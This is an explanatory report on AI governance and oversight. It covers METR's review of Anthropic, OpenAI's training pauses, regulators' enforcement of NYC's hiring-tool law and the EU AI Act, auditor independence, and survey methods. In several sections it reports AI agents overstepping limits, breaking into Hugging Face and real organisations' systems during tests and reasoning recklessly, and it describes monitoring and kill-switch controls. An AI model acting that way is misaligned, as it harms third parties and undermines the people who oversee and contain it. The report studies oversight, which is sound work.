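Readers can't check much of this for themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on missing evidence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. The difference may be due to the subject, since details of how a company speeds up its research are worth more to a rival than most safety findings.

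On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Under the policy, either an observed or an expected speed-up is enough. It is unclear whether METR's work changed the company's mind. Anthropic had its own reasons for caution, because it was about to sell shares to the public and a company that misleads investors in such a filing can be sued.

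### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In the same period it held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that this version "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

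A company loses time and money through decisions like these, so they suggest more strongly than a written policy does that safety staff have some influence. They are weaker evidence that the framework works, because the pause followed an incident, and a framework is supposed to catch dangers through tests before anything goes wrong. OpenAI also set the standard, judged the model against it and decided when to resume.

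This was OpenAI's second pause in two months. In August it had disclosed a two-week pause of some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) described the procedure OpenAI introduced then. Monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run.

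After the September pause, OpenAI changed its procedures again, as it explains in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*:

- Frontier training runs without live internet access.
- The company's strongest models continually test the containment.
- A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.
- A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

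The 35 seconds start when somebody gives the order. If the August time limits still apply, an hour could pass before anyone gives it. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that time, so the time staff need to recognise a problem matters far more than the speed of the switch.

OpenAI also began to use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal. Training resumed three days after publication, and the published guidelines don't show how much of the documentation was ready.

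Axios reported on 19 August that, according to Anthropic, its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that, after incidents of its own, it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The two pauses may have differed a lot in scope, but someone who had read only the news before 31 August would have thought that OpenAI had stopped work and Anthropic hadn't needed to.

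### Safety tests that reached real systems

Those incidents arose from a safety test, the second step of the framework. Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well it can break into computers by having it attack invented targets. Anthropic removes the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards so that they don't hide what it can do, so the test environment has to be sealed. In several tests by an outside supplier, Irregular, the environment wasn't sealed, and Claude models reached the internet and gained access to the systems of real organisations.

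Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the connection. Nobody had checked every route to the internet before the tests began, and nobody was watching the logs of these tests as they ran. Anthropic later admitted that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. That spring it had assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, but this work had left out evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

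Anthropic found the problem only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. It then moved quickly.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | Earliest known incident, which Anthropic discovered in August |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts to review 141,006 test runs and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
| 24 July | It identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | It notifies Irregular and contacts the three affected organisations, one of which it can't reach at first |
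| 30 July | It publishes its account |
| 31 August | It publishes new rules for outside testers |
| 9 September | It discloses the January incident and revises its explanation |

The two organisations the developer could reach immediately had not noticed anything. As with the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, the developer was far better placed than the victims to find out what had happened.

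Anthropic's first review missed some test runs, including one that contained the January incident. The company found them while collecting records for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar severity. An outside review can evidently help before the evaluator reaches any conclusion, because the company has to organise its records.

Anthropic also withdrew part of its July explanation. It had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, because the models kept describing the real systems as part of a simulation. In September it concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too heavily on their stated beliefs. Both explanations can be true, since a sealed environment would have prevented the incidents and a better-behaved model might have stopped by itself.

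Anthropic now requires outside testers to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, tell the model explicitly what is off limits, and monitor runs in real time with the power to stop them. Anthropic adopted the same rules internally, but it has to trust its partners to follow them when they run tests on their own equipment.

Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for too long. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Anthropic doesn't say how many warnings staff dismissed or what share they dismissed wrongly, so one can't judge whether the reviewers were careless or had too many false alarms to handle.

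### When staff talk to outside evaluators

An evaluator such as METR depends on the developer's employees to explain what the records mean. In early October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company alleged a pattern of violations but did not give details or link the dismissals to METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

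The researchers give three different accounts of why they lost their jobs. Korbak reported being told verbally that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Wang was told it concerned access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that OpenAI had granted this access for recruiting, that Wang asked for its removal, and that Wang accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. Balesni, who had worked with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety before OpenAI's near-term interests. All three deny leaking information to the press.

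OpenAI has published neither the policies it says were broken nor the messages in question, so nobody outside the company can settle whether the violations occurred. The company may be right about them and have good reasons not to describe them. An employee with access to unreleased models could do real harm by sharing the wrong file, even with an evaluator.

But the letter raises a problem whoever is right. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time" during the investigation. If so, employees answering METR's questions had to guess where the limits were. A cautious employee would send only what a lawyer had approved, and METR would learn little beyond what the company had chosen to tell it. The three also say that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. This is plausible, but it is their impression, and no survey of OpenAI's staff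 has tested it.

SB 53's whistleblower protections would not clearly cover an employee who reports a serious danger to a private evaluator. They cover reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company.

The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the misconfigured tests partly does this. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and permits employees to share confidential information with METR. Such a clause would make it much harder for a company to treat an ordinary answer to an evaluator's question as a breach, though staff may still hold back because they worry about their careers.

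## How regulators and auditors check compliance

METR could look at Anthropic's records only because Anthropic agreed. A regulator can often demand records even if the company objects, but it needs more than that power, because a case normally passes through five stages and can fail at any of them.

| Stage | What the regulator needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | A complaint, an incident report or a search of its own | The people affected don't know about the system |
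| Investigation | Power to demand records, and staff who understand them | Staff read only what the company has published |
| Finding | A rule clear enough to prove a breach | Nobody can establish whether the rule covers the system |
| Penalty | Power to fine, and lawyers to defend the fine | The fine costs less than complying |
| Changed behaviour | A second check some months later | The company pays and carries on as before |

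New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces both Local Law 144, which covers hiring tools, and the city's sick-leave law. According to the New York City Comptroller, the department received 291 sick-leave complaints in the year to June 2020 and 178 the year after. If the department can't negotiate a settlement, its lawyers take the case to an administrative law judge. Over those two years, employers reportedly faced about $433,000 in fines, and 4,854 employees won about $2.7 million in restitution.

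### Two complaints in two years

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published an audit of how the department had enforced Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints about automated hiring tools in that period (Hoodline, 2026).

The auditors also called the city's 311 hotline, posing as people with a complaint. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 per cent of these calls never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a post on an IT company's blog, says that three of the 12 calls went to the right place. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

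Misrouted calls explain little of the shortage of complaints, though. If a quarter of calls get through, the two recorded complaints suggest about eight attempts. Twelve test calls are too few to measure that rate well, but even if only one call in 20 got through, there would have been about 40 attempts, compared with 469 sick-leave complaints in two years. The comparison is rough because the sick-leave law covers many more people.

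The larger problem is that rejected applicants usually see only the rejection, whereas workers know when an employer refuses to pay for a sick day. "Job-seekers are none the wiser," the journalist Hilke Schellmann says in Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. To complain, an applicant has to suspect that software scored them, know about the law, have reason to think the employer broke it, and find the right office.

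As an invented example, suppose employers use unaudited tools on 10,000 applicants. If 5 per cent of the applicants suspect this, a tenth of those know about the law, and a tenth of those complain, there will be five complaints. At the hotline's success rate, about one would get through. The losses multiply in this way whatever the figures are.

The law requires employers to notify applicants, but applicants who get no notice lose their best clue that a tool was used. The department is therefore least likely to hear about the employers it most needs to investigate. Applicants also have little to gain from complaining, because the law provides for fines but not compensation. If they think the tool discriminated against them, they have to file a separate complaint with the city's human rights commission, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

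### One problem or seventeen

The department reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the bias auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

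The problems are only potential ones, and one company may account for several, so they don't show that more than half of the companies broke the law. The 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had posted an audit, so neither review covered employers that had posted nothing. The comparison is better evidence of how the department performed, since it reviewed the same companies and missed nearly all the potential problems the state auditors found.

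Part of the reason was a lack of money and expertise. About five months before the audit came out, Mayuga (2025) told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and would continue with an "education-first approach". But the department already had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" and could ask the city's technology office for help, both of which would have been cheaper than new staff. The auditors found that it had used neither in deciding whether companies had broken the law.

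In its response, the department said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point carries little weight, since a department that waits for complaints and receives two would see no such evidence even if most employers were breaking the law.

It accepted 10 of the audit's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, checks that employers renew their audits each year, and investigations that include interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It refused to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. It also refused to investigate all 17 potential violations the auditors had found, so the number of actual violations among them may never be known.

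Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani appoints pro labor lawyer to run worker protection agency* (2025) reported that the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said before taking office that many laws went unenforced for lack of money and promised to double the department's budget. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division under a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale defends companies in such investigations and so has a reason to emphasise the risk, but the department does have more capacity than before.

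Levine can also issue subpoenas, so the department can order an employer to disclose which tools it uses and how much weight it gives their scores. Without that information, *Null Compliance* could not establish which employers the law covered. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an AI complaints office inside the department, with an online portal, but this would help only applicants who already suspect that software rejected them.

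Extra inspections don't guarantee better compliance either. "The Value of Regulatory Discretion" (2018), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports a trial in Gujarat, India, in which the environmental regulator roughly doubled its inspections of randomly chosen factories. Those factories complied only slightly more often, and their average pollution did not clearly fall. The regulator was already using its own judgement to find the worst polluters, and the extra visits mostly found lesser violations that it seldom punished. New York's department has hardly any experience of choosing which employers to inspect under Local Law 144. It could start with large employers that are known customers of a hiring-software company but have posted no audit.

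### What New York City fixed between two audits

The Comptroller has also audited how public bodies govern their own AI. The first audit, in 2023, examined four city agencies, including the police and the education department, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". An audit of four state agencies followed in April 2025. According to Government Technology, the state was using AI for tasks such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls and catching fraudulent driving licence applications, with too little central guidance and oversight.

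In August 2026 the Comptroller reviewed the city's progress on three recommendations from 2023 and found all of them "partially implemented". That label covers a wide range of progress, so this table combines the details reported in City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) and in Smart Cities Dive.

| Subject | In place by April 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
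| Definition of AI | Work on definitions | Agreement on what counts as AI |
| Guidance | Preliminary guidance on generative AI | Requirements for approving tools; a definition of acceptable use |
| Risk assessment | A process in development, which agencies use voluntarily | Procedures for data quality and for monitoring accuracy and bias |
| Inventory | Agencies report their own tools | A complete list |
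| Complaints | No formal process | A way for the public to raise concerns |

Most of what the city completed in three years was documents and meetings, including those of a new steering committee. Most of the items it has not completed would affect a particular tool. The city replied that its March report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. Agencies may be reporting more fully or using more AI.

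A mayor can also undo earlier progress. In 2022, Eric Adams abolished the post of the city official responsible for algorithms, as City & State (2023) reported. The city council has since ordered the creation of an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess tools and take complaints. The office was due by June 2026, but by August the city had budgeted for six positions and announced nothing further about its work. The Comptroller can publicise such delays but can't order the city to end them.

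### The European Commission's first cases

The European Commission has much stronger powers over the companies that develop general-purpose models. The AI Act's duties for these companies began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission couldn't enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to:

- demand documents and information;
- evaluate a model itself, if necessary with outside experts and access to the source code;
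- require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. By comparison, New York City's maximum for one hiring tool is about $550,000 a year.

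The first companies to face these powers will probably be OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission's AI Office could open formal proceedings in December, though the decision might slip into January. On 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies to its questions, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

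Unlike New York's department, the Commission had no trouble finding a lead, because the companies had themselves published accounts of the incidents. Establishing that they broke the Act may be harder. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the failed tests.

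The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agent reached Hugging Face. That argument seems strained, since the Act uses the phrase for planned trials and nobody planned the break-in. The Commission might have a better argument that the exemption can't cover a model already on sale when the incident happened. OpenAI could also object that its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, before the Commission could fine anyone. The Commission might reply that the duties already applied then, or that the underlying weaknesses continued into August.

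If the exemption is found to apply, the Commission would have little power over developers until their product was on sale. That would leave a large gap in the rules, because developers run their most dangerous tests before release, often with a model's safeguards switched off.

### Are national authorities ready?

The benefits office will answer to a national authority, which will supervise most high-risk systems. These authorities have until December 2027 to prepare, when the main rules start to apply, but many governments were late even in naming them, which costs less than staffing them. The Act requires each authority to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and fundamental rights, but private companies pay such people far more than most public bodies can.

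The experience of data protection authorities gives some idea of what to expect. For *GDPR in Practice* (2024), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 of their staff from all 27 member states. Many described too little money, too few technical experts, and so many complaints that they had little time for investigations of their own. Regulators seldom say they have enough money, so these accounts call for some caution. Having to handle every complaint is nearly the opposite of New York's difficulty, but it can make a regulator as passive as receiving none would.

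Complaints should be easier to make under the AI Act than in New York. Anyone can complain to the authority about a breach, and deployers must tell people when a high-risk system is used to make or support decisions about them. Someone refused a benefit would therefore know that software had scored their application. But an office that wrongly decides its software isn't high-risk won't send a notice, leaving its claimants as uninformed as job applicants in New York.

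### Who pays the auditor

Another solution is to make companies pay for regular outside checks, so that the regulator needs fewer inspectors. Illinois was the first US state to pass such a law for large developers of advanced AI. Annual independent audits become compulsory there in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do for financial audits, an auditor who reports bad news risks losing the client. New York's bias audits already have this weakness. The city's rules disqualify anyone who helped to develop or use the tool, works for the employer or the software company, or has a financial interest in either. But the employer can still pay for the audit and hire a different auditor the next year.

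The best evidence on this problem comes from another trial in Gujarat, which Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013). Factories there had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Under this system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. When independent technicians measured again, they found that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

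For two years the researchers and the regulator changed the auditing arrangements for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors to these plants at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than those at the other plants to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. This result matters more, because the purpose of an audit is to change what the factory does.

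Many auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference can't be due to their skill or character. But the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the repeat measurements and bonuses may have caused much of it.

Two other studies more closely isolate the effect of who hires or pays the assessor. In a laboratory market, Brian Mayhew and Joel Pike (2004) found that auditors compromised their independence less often when investors, rather than managers, hired them. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. Moody's began charging companies for ratings in 1970, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. In between, Moody's ratings were higher on average. Once Standard & Poor's charged companies too,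 its ratings rose to match. It is hard to think of another reason for the gap to close just then, although this wasn't a randomised trial.

A state could copy most of the Gujarat system by collecting a fee from each AI developer and assigning the auditors itself. Repeating an AI evaluation would be harder than remeasuring a chimney's emissions, because the second evaluator would need access to the same version of the model, often with its safeguards removed. Assigning auditors at random also requires a reasonable number of qualified ones, and audits can take a long time. METR needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to assess little more than how fast the company's research was accelerating.

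## How researchers measure the gap, and what each method can show

Most researchers who study AI governance get far less access than METR had at Anthropic. They read what an organisation publishes, survey its managers, or try to use its services as a customer would, and their conclusions depend heavily on the method they choose. In the benefits office, a survey of managers would find a policy on human review, while the log would show four-second approvals. Only someone who reopened the files could tell how many rejections were wrong.

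### What each method observes

| Method | What the researcher sees | Typical error | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding public documents | Published policies, reports and promises | Treats silence as absence, and good writing as good work | Output |
| Checking from outside as an ordinary user | What an applicant or customer can find | Can't tell an exempt organisation from one that breaks the rule | Output, sometimes practice |
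| Survey | What respondents know and will admit | Flattering answers, or the wrong respondent | Reported output and practice |
| Interviews | How people explain their work | Few people, often volunteers | Reported practice |
| Workplace observation | What staff do while someone is there | Staff behave better than usual | Practice |
| Records request | Internal documents, mostly from public bodies | Nobody wrote the record, or lawyers blacked it out | Output, sometimes practice |
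| System logs | Clicks, times and overrides | Shows the action but not the thought behind it | Practice |
| Field experiment | The difference a change makes | One workplace may not resemble others | Practice and outcome |
| Official audit with legal access | Records an organisation might prefer to keep private | Narrow remit, or auditors who lack technical skill | Output and practice, seldom outcome |

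Coding a document means reading it against a fixed list of questions and recording each answer. This takes little enough work that researchers can cover thousands of companies. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) is one of the largest exercises of this kind. According to Altiorem's summary of the report, it covers 2,972 companies, and only 13 per cent align their AI strategy with a formal framework. Companies that follow a framework without announcing it are counted as not following one.

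Documents can also change faster than practice. Fowler (2026), in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*, reports that AI disclosure among the large US companies in the S&P 500 rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025. Investors had begun to ask about AI, so part of that rise probably came from companies adding paragraphs to their annual reports without changing their practice.

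A less obvious weakness of outside checks is that searchers can mistake other documents for the ones they are looking for. The students who searched for New York's bias audits were told to record anything that might plausibly be relevant. *Null Compliance* reports that only 31 per cent of the items they flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports. The rest included privacy notices, diversity statements and financial audits. The researchers checked the evidence and removed the false finds, but a team that skipped this step could have greatly overstated compliance.

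A records request can obtain documents that an organisation never meant to publish. In Britain, the Public Law Project, a legal charity, used one to get the analysis that found disparities in the benefits department's fraud model. But a request can only obtain records that exist. An office that has never calculated its override rate can truthfully reply that it doesn't have the figure, so it is usually better to ask for the log itself with the names removed.

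Logs cover every case, including those from before anyone planned a study, but the times they record can be too short or too long. A clerk who spends 20 minutes with a paper file and then opens the screen to confirm will leave a four-second record. Another clerk may open a file, go to lunch and leave a record of 45 minutes. Researchers have to watch a few clerks at work to interpret the times.

Interviews are best at explaining why people act as they do. They revealed, for example, that German project teams cut down their plans before the compliance unit saw them, which no log would have recorded. It therefore helps to combine methods with different weaknesses. Two surveys of managers may agree only because managers everywhere overrate their own controls, so agreement between a survey and a log would be much stronger evidence.

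### Why company surveys give such different figures

In September 2026, the accounting and consulting firm EY published a survey of senior AI executives (EY, 2026). *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026) describes the sample as 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion. Of these, 98 per cent said their company had a formal AI governance policy. Yet 26 per cent said their company couldn't detect unauthorised AI agents in its own systems, and 47 per cent said it had at some point bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline.

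Since 98 per cent of the companies said they had a policy and 26 per cent said they could not detect such agents, at least 24 per cent must have said both. By the same arithmetic, at least 45 per cent had a policy and had bypassed governance. The survey therefore shows a gap within the same companies, at least by their own account. Respondents had little reason to invent these admissions, so they are more believable than the claims to have a policy.

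The size of the gap is much harder to judge. A company doesn't know about the agents it has failed to detect, so some of the other 74 per cent may be wrong about their defences. The phrase "at some point" covers both a company that skipped one review in three years and one that skips them every week. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, repeats the 47 per cent figure without giving a frequency.

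The results of two other surveys seem bleaker. The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Governance Gap* reports that 87 per cent of organisations had formal principles or policies, but only 22 per cent said these worked effectively in practice. In AuditBoard's *From blueprint to reality*, only 25 per cent had a "fully implemented" programme.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
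| EY, September 2026 | 202 senior decision-makers, US public companies worth over $1 billion | Is there a formal policy? | 98% |
| American Arbitration Association, May 2026 | 500 senior legal and executive leaders, revenue of at least $100 million | Are there formal principles or policies? | 87% |
| The same survey | The same leaders | Do they work effectively in practice? | 22% |
| AuditBoard, June 2025 | 412 audit, risk and IT professionals, revenue of at least $100 million | Is the programme fully implemented? | 25% |

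Chance can't explain these differences. If the surveys had used random samples, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points on EY's 98 per cent and 4 points on AuditBoard's 25 per cent.

Most of the gap comes from how the survey questions are worded. Surveys that ask about similar things produce roughly similar results, with about nine in ten large companies having a policy and about a quarter describing it as fully in place or working well. "Fully" is also a strict standard, because a company that has finished nine of its ten planned steps has to answer no.

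A graphic in AuditBoard's report describes the 75 per cent of organisations without a fully implemented AI governance programme as having one "only drafted". That can't be right, because the same report says 67 per cent of organisations formally assess the risks of outside suppliers' AI. At least 42 per cent must therefore do this without a fully implemented programme. HRD's *Few employers have fully implemented AI governance* changed "fully implemented" to "fully operational", which sounds more like a finding about whether the programme works.

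Small changes in wording also matter in surveys about boards. Nearly all of AuditBoard's respondents (96 per cent) reported "some level" of board or executive engagement with AI governance. But a survey of 950 business leaders by the accounting firm Grant Thornton found that 48 per cent of boards had set no expectations for AI governance, according to Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026). A board that had received one presentation on AI governance but set no expectations could count in both figures.

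The American Arbitration Association concludes that weak governance isn't a resources problem, because only 6 per cent of respondents chose adequate resources as the main difference between effective and ineffective governance. That figure doesn't support the conclusion, because a company can be short of staff and still think something else matters more. In AuditBoard's survey, 34 per cent named limited resources as a barrier.

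Official surveys of AI use show the effect of wording more clearly. Until late 2025, the US Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". When it asked instead about "any of its business functions", the share saying yes rose from about 10 to 17 per cent, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The share rose because many businesses had already been using AI for marketing or accounts, which the old question left out.

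The choice of sample can matter even more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares two estimates from late 2025. About 18 per cent of US businesses used AI, but 78 per cent of the labour force worked at a business that did. Both can be true because 95 per cent of businesses have fewer than 50 employees, while over half of all workers work for the 0.9 per cent that have 250 or more.

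The same thing would happen with governance policies. Suppose that 20 per cent of businesses with fewer than 50 staff have an AI policy, along with 40 per cent of those with 50 to 249 and 90 per cent of larger ones. With the business sizes Allen gives:

- share of businesses with a policy = 0.95 × 20 + 0.041 × 40 + 0.009 × 90 ≈ 21 per cent
- share of workers at a business with a policy = 0.266 × 20 + 0.173 × 40 + 0.562 × 90 ≈ 63 per cent

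EY surveyed only companies worth over $1 billion, and 70 per cent of the organisations in the American Arbitration Association's survey had revenue of at least $1 billion, according to its press release, *Most Organizations Have AI Governance; Few Say It Works in Practice* (2026). Neither survey's results can be applied to a small employer or a benefits office. ISACA, an association of IT professionals, found that only 31 per cent of the European organisations it surveyed had a formal and comprehensive AI policy, as reported in AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Less than half of businesses have an AI governance policy*.

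### Whether the respondent knows the answer

A survey's accuracy also depends on what its respondents know. EY (2025) asked senior executives to identify the right controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12 per cent answered correctly. Chief risk officers did no better, at 11 per cent. Other surveys rely on people in similar roles to report whether their companies' controls are in place.

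Survey respondents sometimes report figures that nobody could know. In EY's *autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), 500 leaders at large US technology companies reported that 52 per cent of departments' AI projects had no formal approval or oversight. But unapproved projects are the most likely to be missing from any list, so the figure is better read as a sign that executives are worried than as a count.

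Half of those leaders also said that their AI governance or ethics heads could independently halt a high-priority project. In the survey of 351 organisations described earlier, only 20 per cent of respondents said the main governance role could approve or veto AI systems. Technology companies with at least 5,000 employees may well give these roles more power, but confirming this would require a list of projects actually halted.

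When respondents rate their own companies, their answers can also suggest relationships that don't exist. PwC (2025) found that 78 per cent of companies at its "strategic" stage of responsible AI rated themselves very effective at setting priorities, compared with 35 per cent at the "training" stage. An optimistic manager might give the company a high score on both questions. The groups were also small, with 86 and 65 respondents. The American Arbitration Association found that 63 per cent of extensive AI users reported a clear process for escalating incidents, compared with 3 per cent of limited users. This comparison has a similar problem, although optimism alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

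### What the sponsor sells

Most of these surveys come from firms with a commercial interest in the results. EY, for example, sells assurance, meaning independent reviews of a company's controls. Neely highlights EY's finding that 92 per cent of organisations that put AI through formal assurance reviews discovered problems. That may be true, but nearly any review of a complicated system will find some problems, so the figure would be more useful with a count of how many were serious.

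AuditBoard sells software for audit and risk management, and its survey respondents were potential customers. They were decision-makers and "purchase influencers" from an online panel, according to Accounting Today's *For AI governance execution lags far behind ambition*. AuditBoard also reports that fewer than 15 per cent of them blamed a lack of tools, even though this finding does not help it sell software.

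A survey's sponsor can get an alarming result without falsifying anything, by choosing which answer to put in the headline. In December 2026, EY and Oxford Economics published a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders. Only 6 per cent had monitoring, detection and recovery in place for most or all of their AI agents (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 2026). Two EY surveys less than three months apart could therefore support a headline that a quarter of organisations lack control of their agents, or one that 94 per cent lack it.

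These surveys still show where companies admit to problems. They would be far more useful if sponsors published the full questionnaire, the response rate and the share who answered "don't know", and asked each respondent for one document or log entry to support a flattering answer.

### Which organisations let researchers in

Observation, logs and experiments avoid many of these problems, but somebody has to agree to them. *Null Compliance* cites research showing that firms have a reason to share data when they expect favourable results. Some avoid measuring a problem because the measurement could become evidence against them.

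Suppose 40 of 100 benefits offices review claims carefully. Half of the careful offices agree to take part in a study, but only a tenth of the others do. The researchers visit 20 careful offices and six careless ones, and find careful review at 77 per cent of them, nearly twice the true share. If they knew nothing about the 74 offices that refused, they could conclude only that between 20 and 94 per cent of all offices review claims carefully.

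An office may refuse to take part in a study because it is short of staff or worried about claimants' privacy, so refusal isn't evidence of bad practice. Researchers can narrow the possible explanations by comparing participants with refusers on a public measure, such as how often tribunals overturn their decisions.

Legal restrictions can further limit the evidence after researchers gain access to a company. Confidentiality agreements can discourage staff from talking, as they did in the interviews on AI agents, and a company may insist on approving quotations or removing results before publication. Researchers should at least negotiate the right to say what kind of material the company removed, as METR did at Anthropic.

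Staff also behave differently when someone is watching. Jocelyn Srigley and colleagues (2014) used electronic counters to record how often hospital staff used hand-cleaning dispensers. Staff used dispensers about two and a half times as often when a human auditor could see them. The auditor's records would have been accurate, but they would have greatly overstated how often staff used the dispensers on an ordinary day.

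### A study of the power to overrule

Researchers could test one duty, that a competent person must be able to overrule the system, in benefits offices that use the same scoring software. A study done before the duty applies would measure how ready the offices are.

The duty of human oversight has several parts, and each can fail separately. A clerk may have an override button but no permission to use it, or permission but no payslips to check. Researchers should turn each part into something they can observe, and publish what would count as failure before they collect any data.

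| Part of the duty | How to check it | Counts as failure if |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Each clerk decides 20 closed claims with the recommendation removed and no time limit | Clerks decide fewer than 80 per cent correctly |
| A working control | Trace 20 past overrides per office through to the payment | Any override had no effect |
| Authority | Read managers' targets and interview clerks in private | A rule or target discourages overrides |
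| Time and information | Compare logs and observed work with the time a careful review takes | The workload doesn't allow that time, or the evidence is missing |
| Use of the power | Plant claims with wrong recommendations | Clerks catch fewer than half |
| Result for claimants | Reassess real claims independently | Review leaves as many errors as the software alone |

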